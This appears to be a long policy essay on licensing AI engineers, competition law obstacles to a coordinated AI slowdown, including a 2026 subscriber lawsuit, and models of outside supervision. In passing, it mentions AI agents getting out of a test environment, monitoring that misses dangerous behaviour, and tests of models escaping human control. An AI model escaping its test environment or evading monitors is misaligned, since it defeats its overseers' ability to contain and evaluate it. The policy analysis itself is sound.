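Certification is a statement by a recognised authority that a person is competent, but people can work without it. Registration puts a person on a professional body's list after the body has checked their skills against its standards. The body can remove a name, but this does little harm to someone whose employer never looks at the list. A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do the work. The computing society ACM made much the same distinction between certification and licensing in its magazine, Communications of the ACM.

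Some governments protect only a job title. NiFhaolain and colleagues point out that every Canadian province and territory reserves the title "software engineer". Each has its own rules about the work itself, so a person who may not use the title may still be able to write the same programs under the title "developer".

A full licence has five parts. The table shows them for the professional engineer's licence in the United States, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson described in 2002 in Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*

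| Part | American professional engineers | What an AI licence would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of work | Services sold directly to the public, and designs that a state agency must approve | Whether it covers collecting data and testing models as well as training them |
| Entry | Accredited degree, eight-hour examination, four years' experience, second examination, references | Which degrees count, and how to keep an examination up to date |
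| Code of practice | Among other duties, engineers must stay within their own competence | How much testing and isolation is enough |
| Disciplinary board | The state can fine an engineer | Who sits on the board |
| Loss of the right to practise | The state can withdraw the licence | Whether the person can do the same work under another title or in another country |

Fewer people need this licence than its name suggests. Only the person who authorises a design for submission to the state needs one, even if hundreds of people worked on the design, and nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers held the licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers.

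### Software engineering in Texas

From 1937, Texas required a licence to use "engineer" as a professional title. In June 1998 its engineering board voted to add software engineering to the specialities it licensed. The board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society for help with the examinations, and Communications of the ACM reported that both agreed.

ACM soon changed its mind, and in May 1999 its council resolved that licensing software engineers was "premature and would not be effective" at making software more reliable. In June 2000 it pulled out of its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to the licensing effort.

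Knight and Leveson had chaired an ACM task force on the question, and some of its objections concerned the details of the American licence. Candidates had to pass a general exam that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The examiners used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had sued over subjective marking. Updating an exam took about three years. An engineer whose software was sold in every state might need a licence in each one. A legislature could remove all these obstacles by designing a new licence for software.

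Other objections would apply to a new licence too. The task force found no agreed and comprehensive body of knowledge about building safety-critical software, so an examiner could not say what a competent engineer must know. ACM's council feared that the public would read a licence as an assurance of reliable software, which nobody could honestly give. Knight and Leveson also expected licensed engineers to face malpractice suits and need insurance, costing as much as $50,000 a year in some professions. They warned that courts and insurers might eventually have more influence than engineers over what counted as good practice.

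Dennis Frailey, who had helped advise the Texas board, argued for licensing in *Licensing Software Engineers* (Communications of the ACM, 1999). He thought writing a licence would force the field to define and organise its knowledge. He accepted that a licence guarantees nothing, but pointed out that a college degree doesn't either. He added that medical licences improve a patient's odds without preventing all malpractice. He also warned that if computer scientists refused to take part, others would write the rules. One state's senate had heard mainly from a trade-school lobbyist before it passed a bill allowing trade schools to award engineering degrees.

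The Texas licence had less effect than either supporters or opponents had expected. Donald Bagert, another adviser to the board, reported in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (Communications of the ACM) that 44 people held it in May 2002. Many had probably used a rule that let engineers with at least 12 years' experience skip the examinations. Bagert knew of no evidence that companies had left the state, as opponents had predicted they would. Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi, professors at Rice University in Houston who were sceptical of licensing, wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (Communications of the ACM) that it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it in four years. The only change they could report at Rice was that their software engineering course had been renamed "software construction".

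A national examination followed in 2013. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), engineering societies and the Texas board developed it together. NCEES, the council that runs American engineering examinations, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings, an average of 16 per sitting. Only 19 people registered for April 2018, and the council dropped the examination after April 2019. IEEE-USA InSight partly blamed the general examination, which candidates still had to pass first, because many good software engineers lacked the background for it.

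Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, attributed the failure of the American licence for software engineers to limited interest outside Texas, generous exemptions and weak enforcement. She thought it was a bad sign for licensing AI developers. But the licence was nearly voluntary, since most software engineers could do the same job without it. Its failure is good evidence that engineers won't seek a credential they don't need, but little evidence of what would happen if a company could not release its product without a licensed engineer's signature.

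### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, made the most detailed case for a compulsory licence in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She had called the idea "self-governance with the force of law" in a shorter essay, Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*. Her plan has six steps:

1. Universities add compulsory courses on safety, security and ethics to their AI degrees.
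2. Congress creates a federal licensing board, which includes members of the public.
3. The board defines which tasks count as AI engineering and revises the definition as the work changes.
4. The board and professional associations write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, on which thousands of experts worked for six years.
5. The board investigates complaints from colleagues and the public. It can order training, impose fines, or suspend or revoke a licence.
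6. People harmed by an engineer's bad work can sue for malpractice, and employers probably pay for the insurance.

Sharma's opening example is the rush to build AI tools against COVID-19 in 2020. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in under four weeks, and hospitals used them on patients. A review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course from scans and found none fit for clinical use. The reviewers blamed basic errors in how developers trained and tested the models. Licensing is well suited to addressing this kind of failure, because an exam can test whether candidates know how to avoid basic errors and a board can recognise such errors afterwards.

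Sharma bases her rule about responsibility on the 1981 collapse of walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The engineer in charge argued that each person on the project was responsible for their own part. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, and held that the engineer who approves the final design with their seal is responsible for all of it. Under Sharma's rule, whoever gave final approval to an AI product would be responsible for everything from the choice of data to the last attempts to make the system misbehave.

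Sharma's licence would cover commercial products but not academic research or open-source work. She compares researchers exploring new AI techniques with physicians who study treatments but don't see patients. The comparison fits a university department much better than a frontier AI company. For example, the people who built the unreleased OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in might not have needed a licence. She acknowledges that research may need other rules.

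### Who else would need a licence

NiFhaolain and colleagues would license far fewer people than Sharma would. Their "AI architect" would sign off on a system at set stages of its development and after any substantial change to it or to the setting where it is used. The architect would also carry insurance. The researchers found that Ireland regulates 229 professions and requires insurance in 69 of them, all in work that can endanger people's health, safety or rights, and they think AI belongs on that list.

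Strümke and colleagues would require every developer of medium-risk and high-risk systems to hold a licence, with risk levels following European law. National societies would keep registers of working developers and write the professional code. Legislation would make membership compulsory but would not dictate the code's contents.

In late 2023 the British barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman proposed in the Law Gazette that regulators should look at the work people do instead of their job titles, as they already do in the City of London's financial firms. An AI professional would be anyone who "develops AI systems in the course of business", including paid staff at a charity.

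Faulty Horizon accounting software led Britain's Post Office to prosecute hundreds of innocent people who ran its branches. After the scandal, BCS, the country's professional body for computing, sought more accountability by calling in 2024 for a public register of people in AI and other high-stakes roles, according to UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off*. It also wanted chief executives to share the responsibility, Futurescot reported. BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) asked the government to require registration for technology jobs in the public sector. In a YouGov poll of 2,202 adults that BCS had commissioned, 85% agreed that IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code. BCS keeps the register it recommends, so it would gain members and influence from the policy.

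| Proposal | Who would need a licence or registration | Who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI products | Academic researchers and open-source contributors |
| NiFhaolain and colleagues | The person who signs off certain systems | Everyone else on the team |
| Strümke and colleagues | All developers of medium-risk and high-risk systems | Developers of low-risk systems |
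| Turner and Goodman, Law Gazette | Anyone paid to develop AI | Unpaid developers |
| BCS, 2025 | Technology staff and contractors in the public sector | Most staff of private AI companies |

Governments have mostly turned to licensing or certifying the people who check AI. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government planned a profession of outside assessors, starting with a voluntary code of ethics, and said that creating a regulated body immediately might be premature. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) announced the launch of the group doing this work, which BCS chairs and which will probably start by certifying AI auditors. In June 2026, members of the US House released a draft bill that would require organisations that verify AI systems to hold a licence (Digital Policy Alert, *Operational licence requirement for independent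 verification organisation*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists new safety laws in Illinois and New York, but these regulate companies rather than individual developers.

Nigeria has the broadest proposal. TechCabal's *Nigeria's AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users* (2025) describes a bill that would require anyone who develops or uses AI in the country to have a licence. Such a rule would be very hard to enforce because it would cover students who use chatbots as well as developers of frontier models. Nigeria had not enacted any standalone AI law by August 2026, according to Buza and Taha (2026).

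### When an engineer refuses to sign

An engineer at a frontier AI company might have to approve a model on Friday, but learn on Wednesday that the system for monitoring it misses some dangerous behaviour. If the engineer refuses to sign, the employer can accept the refusal and ask someone else to approve the model.

Strümke and colleagues expect the employer to find no one who will sign, because every licensed developer follows the same code. But the employer needs only one signature. If the company has 20 qualified engineers and each independently has a 10% chance of signing, the chance that at least one signs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If fear of losing the licence cuts each engineer's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 18%. The employer's actual chances will be higher, since managers know which engineers are easygoing and will ask them first.

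Accountants call this problem opinion shopping. American securities rules require a listed company that changes its auditor to disclose recent disagreements with the old one, so that investors learn why the auditor left. An AI law could similarly send every refusal to sign to the licensing board and require the next engineer to answer it in writing. If that engineer signed without a good answer, the written record could be used as evidence in a disciplinary hearing.

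For the refusal to hold, four things have to be true:

- The law forbids deployment without a licensed engineer's signature, including deployment inside the company.
- The code is specific enough to show that the monitoring falls short.
- A second engineer who signs anyway risks the same penalty and has seen the reasons for the refusal.
- The company can't dismiss, demote or reassign the engineer for refusing.

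Protection from dismissal is worth less without the rule on signatures, because a company that loses a wrongful dismissal case usually pays compensation. Anthropic, which by August was taking in about $180 million a day, could easily afford to compensate one engineer and release the model anyway. A missing signature would stop the release no matter how much the company was willing to pay.

Engineers still fear dismissal for raising ethical concerns. Tech Monitor reported a BCS survey in which 13% of respondents said their employers had threatened them with discipline or dismissal for reporting such concerns about AI. One IT manager recalled a reprimand and a threat to "my job if I did it again".

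Whistleblower law gives more help to people who report a danger than to people who refuse to approve one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A risk counts as catastrophic under the law only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, but releasing a badly monitored model may be legal, so employees who refuse to approve the release may not be protected.

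Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches. British law protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety. In May 2025, US senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of AI dangers nationwide. Such laws would have helped the engineer report the faulty monitoring on Wednesday, but a colleague could still have signed on Friday.

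If all four conditions hold, the engineer can stop a release that clearly breaks the code, but licensing is much harder to use for a general slowdown. Sharma wants courts to judge engineers by customary care, the practice that responsible experts in the field accept. She points out that a minority opinion is not malpractice if it has responsible support. AI researchers disagree about pace, so an engineer who approved a fast release could easily find respected experts to defend the decision. Custom also changes with industry practice. If every frontier company tests its models for two weeks, two weeks becomes the standard of care, even if all the engineers would privately prefer two months.

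### Developers abroad, anonymous developers and AI agents

An American board could not discipline an engineer in Hangzhou. Congress could require a locally licensed engineer to approve any foreign model sold in the United States, but that engineer would depend on documents from a developer the board had no authority over. The rule also would not cover the foreign company's internal use of its models. An American company might respond by moving the final approval of its models to an office in a country without licences. Countries could close some of these gaps by recognising each other's decisions. NiFhaolain and colleagues note that some professional regulators in the European Union already have to tell their counterparts when they restrict or ban a member.

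An anonymous developer who publishes open weights has no employer or registered name and may not be paid for the work. Sharma's exemption for open-source projects would cover this person, and Turner and Goodman's limit to paid work would also exclude them if they were unpaid. A board would have to identify the developer before punishing them, and by then thousands of people might have the model.

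A licence could still apply to organisations that use such a model. NiFhaolain and colleagues propose that an AI architect must approve the deployment of a system somebody else developed, so a hospital would need an architect's signature before using a downloaded model on patients. Criminals would ignore this requirement, but for now almost nobody who wants to stay anonymous can afford the expensive part of building a frontier model. An anonymous developer is more likely to alter a model from a known company, and a board could ask that company's engineers why they approved the release of the weights.

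AI agents can't hold licences, and they already write most of Anthropic's internal code, so licensing everyone who writes code would cover a shrinking part of the work. Requiring a licensed person to sign off on the work adapts better, because American engineering law already lets one licensed person approve a design that hundreds of unlicensed people produced.

The person who signs may not be able to check the work. If agents make 10,000 changes to a system in a week and a human needs five minutes to review each one, the reviews take 833 hours, or a full week's work for about 21 people. The signer would have to rely on automated tests, samples and probably other AI systems. The signature would then mean that the company had followed an approved process, and somebody would have to decide which process was good enough. An honest engineer who shared Jakub Pachocki's doubts about monitoring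 might be unable to sign for the most capable models.

### What licences have done in other occupations

Economists have studied licensing mostly in ordinary American jobs, where laws differ from state to state. In 2013 Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that 29% of American workers needed a licence and that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. In 2019 Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared places on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

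Higher pay and fewer workers would be acceptable if licensing made the work much better, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home repairs and found that stricter licensing went with higher prices and less competition, but customers were no more satisfied. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that early American laws requiring midwives to have a licence cut deaths among mothers by about 7%. In 2023, Kleiner and Evan Soltas tried to add up the gains and losses from licensing. For occupations that only some states license, they found that consumers valued the work more, but not enough to offset the losses, leaving a net loss of about 12% of the value that the occupation created.

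AI engineering is more like midwifery than house painting, since mistakes can kill people and customers can't easily judge the work. Sharma notes that even severe critics of licensing accept it under those conditions. But officials could judge whether licensing midwives worked by counting deaths over many births, and they would have no such record for a licence meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

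A smaller workforce might slow AI development, which some supporters of pacing would welcome, but this would be a crude way to do it. The examination would exclude people without the right degree, whether or not they were careful. The richest companies would hire most of those who passed and give the rest of the work to AI agents.

Disciplinary boards have a worse record than examinations. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, spent years observing licensing boards in Tennessee for *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She found them strict with people who worked without a licence but remarkably lenient with licensed members, including doctors who had seriously harmed patients. She blamed this largely on the boards' membership. Her earlier *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) found that the law required 85% of American licensing boards to have a majority of practising members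 of the profession.

Sharma accepts much of this. She quotes descriptions of medical boards as "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded", and of their discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". She proposes more money, public hearings and lay members chosen because they care about enforcement. She would also consider giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards. This would be sensible, though the profession would govern less of its own work with each power that moved to an agency.

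### If the leaders sat on the board

The leaders' warnings strengthen the case for licensing in one respect. Governments usually license work that is dangerous and hard for outsiders to judge, and the heads of the leading companies now say their own work is both. Their staff have also begun to describe good practice, such as how to isolate tests and monitor agents, in enough detail to turn into rules.

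The leaders say that able people, doing what their companies ask, are making AI more capable too quickly. An examination tests competence, so it can't correct that. A code of practice would help only if it limited speed, which is where the companies' interests differ most from the public's.

The same leaders, or people who work for them, would be obvious candidates for the board, since few others have trained a frontier model. They know where the dangers are, so they could write a strict code. They could also require experience that only their own staff have. Using the board's rules to keep out competitors might break competition law. In disciplinary cases, a board member from Anthropic might have to judge an OpenAI engineer whose release had hurt Anthropic's sales, or an Anthropic engineer who had followed Dario Amodei's instructions.

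Sharma suggests a board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers. That would not be enough for frontier AI, because someone who left OpenAI or Anthropic last year could count as non-practising but may still own shares in the company. The law would also have to exclude such shareholders from disciplinary cases, and the board would need enough experts from universities and public institutes who understand frontier models but have no stake in them.

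## When an agreement to slow down breaks competition law

If Anthropic and OpenAI signed a contract to slow down together, it might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements that restrain trade. The typical offender is a cartel, in which competitors agree to charge more, sell less or compete less hard. An agreement to delay better models would also limit what customers can buy, even if the companies made it for safety.

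Suppose two companies each charge $20 a month for a chatbot. Competition would push both to release a better model in March, worth an extra $5 a month to subscribers, but the companies agree to wait until September. The price stays the same, yet each subscriber misses $30 worth of improvement. Plaintiffs who win a private antitrust case in America can collect three times their loss, so the companies could owe $90 per subscriber, or $900 million for ten million subscribers.

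A company that decided by itself to wait until September would not break Section 1, because it would have made no agreement with a competitor. AI companies can therefore legally slow down alone, which their leaders say competition prevents, but they risk breaking the law if they agree to slow down together.

### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Almost every contract restrains trade a little, since a person who promises to sell a house to one buyer can't sell it to another. American courts therefore use two tests to decide which restraints are illegal.

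Some agreements, such as price fixing, are so plainly harmful to competition that courts treat them as automatically illegal (illegal "per se"). The plaintiff must prove that the competitors made the agreement, and the judge will not consider evidence that the price was fair.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. They look at the market, the history of the restriction and the reasons for it, then decide whether it promotes or suppresses competition. In 1711, an English court upheld a bakery seller's promise not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. Without such promises, few people would pay much for a business, because the seller could open another one next door.

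The rule of reason has a misleading name, because judges consider only a restriction's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it. This leaves little room for arguments about safety, as a society of engineers learned in 1978.

### The engineers who would not bid

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom worked as consultants on projects such as bridges, airports and factories. Its code of ethics forbade members to give customers prices they could compare with another engineer's. A customer had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. If the customer insisted on competing bids, the engineer had to withdraw.

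The US government sued the Society in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but argued that the ban protected the public. It said that careful design takes expensive testing and calculation, so engineers who had to offer the lowest price would be tempted to do inferior work. It also said that customers would choose the lowest bidder regardless of skill, and people might get hurt.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the trial court ruled against the Society's ban on competitive bidding without deciding whether bidding was dangerous, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this question did not matter. The ban kept every customer from comparing prices, so the justices could see that it restrained competition without an elaborate study of the industry. In its defence, the Society assumed that competition itself was harmful, but Congress had already decided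 the opposite when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The justices also refused to make an exception for dangerous work. They thought such an exception would amount to repealing the law, because cars, drugs and aircraft parts can kill people too. An industry that believes it needs less competition can ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers have done. All eight justices who took part agreed that the ban was illegal.

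Under the Supreme Court's ruling, any engineer could still decide alone not to quote a price before understanding a project, and the Society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. The Court noted in a footnote that courts had upheld some safety restrictions on how companies marketed a product, provided the restrictions did not harm competition. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, wanted to leave open whether courts might count benefits other than competition when judging a profession's rules.

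The engineers' defence resembles the AI leaders' case for pacing. The Society said that competition on price would tempt engineers into unsafe work, and the AI leaders say that competition on capability has pushed their companies to move too fast. If an AI profession forbade its members to approve any new frontier model before an agreed date, and defended the rule by saying that competition was dangerous, a judge could reject that defence without hearing any evidence about the Hugging Face break-in.

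A rule that members must isolate dangerous tests would be much easier to defend, because each company could still release its model once it had done the work. Such a rule resembles the narrower one on deceptive bids that the engineers could have asked for.

The AI profession could argue that its case is different. The engineers' ban concerned prices, and courts are especially strict about agreements that restrict price competition. The Court also reasoned that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, but Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer, so there was no bargain between them for competition to improve. This is a serious weakness in relying on competition to make AI safe, but pointing it out may not help in court. A collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the justices still told the Society to take its argument to Congress.

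### The dentists who acted for the state

American states may restrict competition without breaking the Sherman Act, and they can sometimes extend this immunity to bodies that act for them. A state licensing board for AI might therefore be able to limit deployment where a private society could not. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) explains when such a board would be immune.

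North Carolina's dental board licensed the state's dentists. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists, and no public official could remove them. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people without dental licences were doing it for less. The dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers.

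State law did not say that whitening teeth counted as dentistry, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters telling its members' competitors to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. It also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling these competitors, who then stopped offering the service. Eight of the board's ten members at the time had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

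The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, acted against the board in 2010. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing plenty of evidence that the procedure was safe when others performed it. The board replied that it was immune because it was a state agency.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not accuse the dentists of bad faith, but wrote that in a self-regulating profession "established ethical standards may blend with private anticompetitive motives", and that even the people involved may find it hard to tell them apart. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board was a state agency and that this should have settled the case.

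Under the ruling, a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. The supervisor must:

- review the substance of the board's decision, and not only its procedure
- have the power to veto or change it
- actually make a decision, since an unused power to intervene is not enough
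- not be active in the market

If California created a board of engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the board banned releases of very capable models for six months, a state official would have to judge whether six months was right for the ban to be immune from competition law. Supporters of professional self-governance usually argue that outsiders can't judge the work, but an official who can't judge it can't supervise the board properly. An official who can judge it has the final say, so an AI profession could not have both immunity for limiting deployment and final authority over the limits.

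A state could avoid the supervision requirement by giving control of the board to people outside the industry. Chinmayi Sharma's proposed board would be federal, so this rule for states would not protect it, and Congress would have to specify how competition law applies to the board in the law that created it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called on companies to pace frontier AI development, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

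The plaintiffs allege that the companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act in public. They say Amodei's essay was a proposal to slow down and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis accepted it. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly in a working group since July. They say that on 15 September OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

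The plaintiffs say they are paying the same price for models that will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. They concede that the agreement has not yet affected any product, because models take months to develop, but argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest.

The plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, but thinks private agreements between powerful companies make this more likely.

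These are all allegations. When Levine updated his account on 3 October, the companies had not yet responded and no judge had allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the court had set the first case conference for 23 December.

The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove that an agreement exists. Competitors can share an opinion, or even behave alike, without agreeing to anything. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but promised no particular slowdown. Google was still crediting self-improvement for its progress in late November, which would be odd if it had agreed to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the autumn, but each gave its own reasons. Records from the working group could be much better evidence if they show competitors discussing when to train or release models.

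The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, in which employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The letter is a weak basis for liability because the signers asked the US government to act. American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. In the engineers' case, the government's lawyers accepted that the Society could keep trying to influence public policy.

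### Amodei's request for a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his suggestion that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if the government did not take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation "to begin the work". The plaintiffs can use Amodei's remark to argue that he knew an agreement might be illegal, and Altman's to argue that OpenAI went ahead anyway.

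Both men could be right, because OpenAI can admit outside evaluators on its own but can't agree with Anthropic on a maximum rate of progress without risking a breach of competition law.

Federal officials could give the companies only limited protection. The Department of Justice can issue a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. Neither would stop subscribers from suing. To remove that risk, the companies would need Congress to pass an exemption.

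Some senators have tried to exempt AI companies from competition law. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff that would exempt the companies when they share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on an attempt to attach an exemption to defence legislation.

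The companies later went beyond Amodei's narrow waiver and approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a way to organise safety talks without an exemption.

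Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are compatible, since a company that wants everyone to slow down could accept either a government limit or permission to negotiate one with its competitors. But under an exemption the companies would write the terms themselves, so Ferguson would have much more reason for suspicion if they pushed hard for the exemption and stopped asking for regulation.

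The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, collects anonymous answers from antitrust experts on how the law should treat agreements to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One said that industries had a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to make AI safe, and wanted the government to regulate them directly.

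The experts disagreed about whether the rule of reason is adequate for judging safety agreements. Several thought it could already be used to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel. One cited the engineers' case and objected that agencies and courts should not weigh safety benefits against lost competition. That objection is decisive against an agreement whose whole purpose is to reduce competition, but it doesn't apply to one that leaves competition intact. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so the answers are informed opinions but don't show what the profession as a whole thinks.

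In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and the FTC were updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

### Which agreements are riskiest

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks AI companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The table ranks the main possibilities from least to most risky under American law. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, since no court has yet ruled on any of these agreements between AI companies.

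| What the companies do | Legal risk | What the risk depends on | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each slows down alone | Very low | Whether they secretly agreed to do it | Settled |
| Jointly ask the government for a limit | Very low | Whether they also agree on a limit among themselves | Largely settled |
| Share reports of incidents | Low | Whether the reports reveal commercial plans | General principle settled, untested for frontier AI |
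| Use common safety tests | Low to moderate | Whether each company decides for itself what to do with the results | General principle settled, untested for frontier AI |
| Adopt a common release standard | Moderate to high | Who writes it, and whether it measures danger or merely causes delay | Untested |
| Jointly limit training or release | High | Whether a court treats it as automatically illegal | Rule against limiting output settled, safety version untested |

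Incident reports can be useful without containing anything a cartel would need. OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents got out of a test environment so that Anthropic could fix the same weakness. But if OpenAI added that it was delaying its next launch until March, Anthropic could relax its own schedule. An independent body could collect the reports and remove details like launch plans before passing the reports on. The nearest official precedent is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that companies could properly share information about cyberattacks.

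Shared tests may even increase competition. If every company publishes its score on the same test for escaping human control, customers can compare models on safety as well as price. The legal risk arises when the companies promise each other not to release any model that scores below 80. A court would then ask why 80 was the right number and whether smaller companies had a fair chance of reaching it.

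Making such a promise through a standards organisation doesn't make it legally safe. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model code. The steel makers said plastic was dangerous. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity, even though the association was respected and many governments adopted its code. A group of leading AI companies could use a release standard against developers of open-weight models in the same way.

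It also matters whether a company can meet the standard sooner by working harder. If the standard requires effective monitoring, companies will compete to build it. A private agreement that everyone must wait 90 days, however good their monitoring, is much closer to a limit on output.

A joint limit on training or release would be the most useful agreement for pacing, but it would also carry the most legal risk for the companies. The plaintiffs in *Buist* compare the agreement they allege to restrictions on output and quality that courts have long condemned. The companies might answer that the limit would preserve the market, because one catastrophe would frighten customers away from all AI. That argument is at least about competition, but a judge could see it as the engineers' defence in different words.

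European law would leave slightly more room for the argument, but the agreement might still be illegal. The law allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike AI companies agreeing to delay a riskier technology, the carmakers had held back a safer one, but the case shows that European regulators will punish competitors for agreeing to limit technical development.

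If a legislature ordered every company to wait 90 days, the companies would not need to agree with each other, so obeying would not make them a cartel. Amodei's November proposals for legislation, which Mowshowitz discusses, take this approach. Congress would then have to decide who would check that the companies waited.

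## Outside supervision of AI companies and their models

Congress could make a government agency, government-authorised private assessors, or an industry body overseen by the government responsible for supervising AI companies and their models. The table shows how each arrangement usually works.

| | Government agency | Authorised assessors | Supervised self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The agency | The government, often with a standards organisation | The industry body, with government approval |
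| Who inspects | Agency staff | Private firms with a government licence | The industry body, often using experts from member companies |
| Who can stop a release | The agency | The assessor, by refusing a certificate, or an agency that acts on its findings | The industry body or the government |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Usually the inspected company | Member companies |

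American airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design. In the European Union, pacemaker manufacturers hire authorised private firms to certify their devices. American stockbrokers answer to FINRA, an industry body that writes rules and can expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

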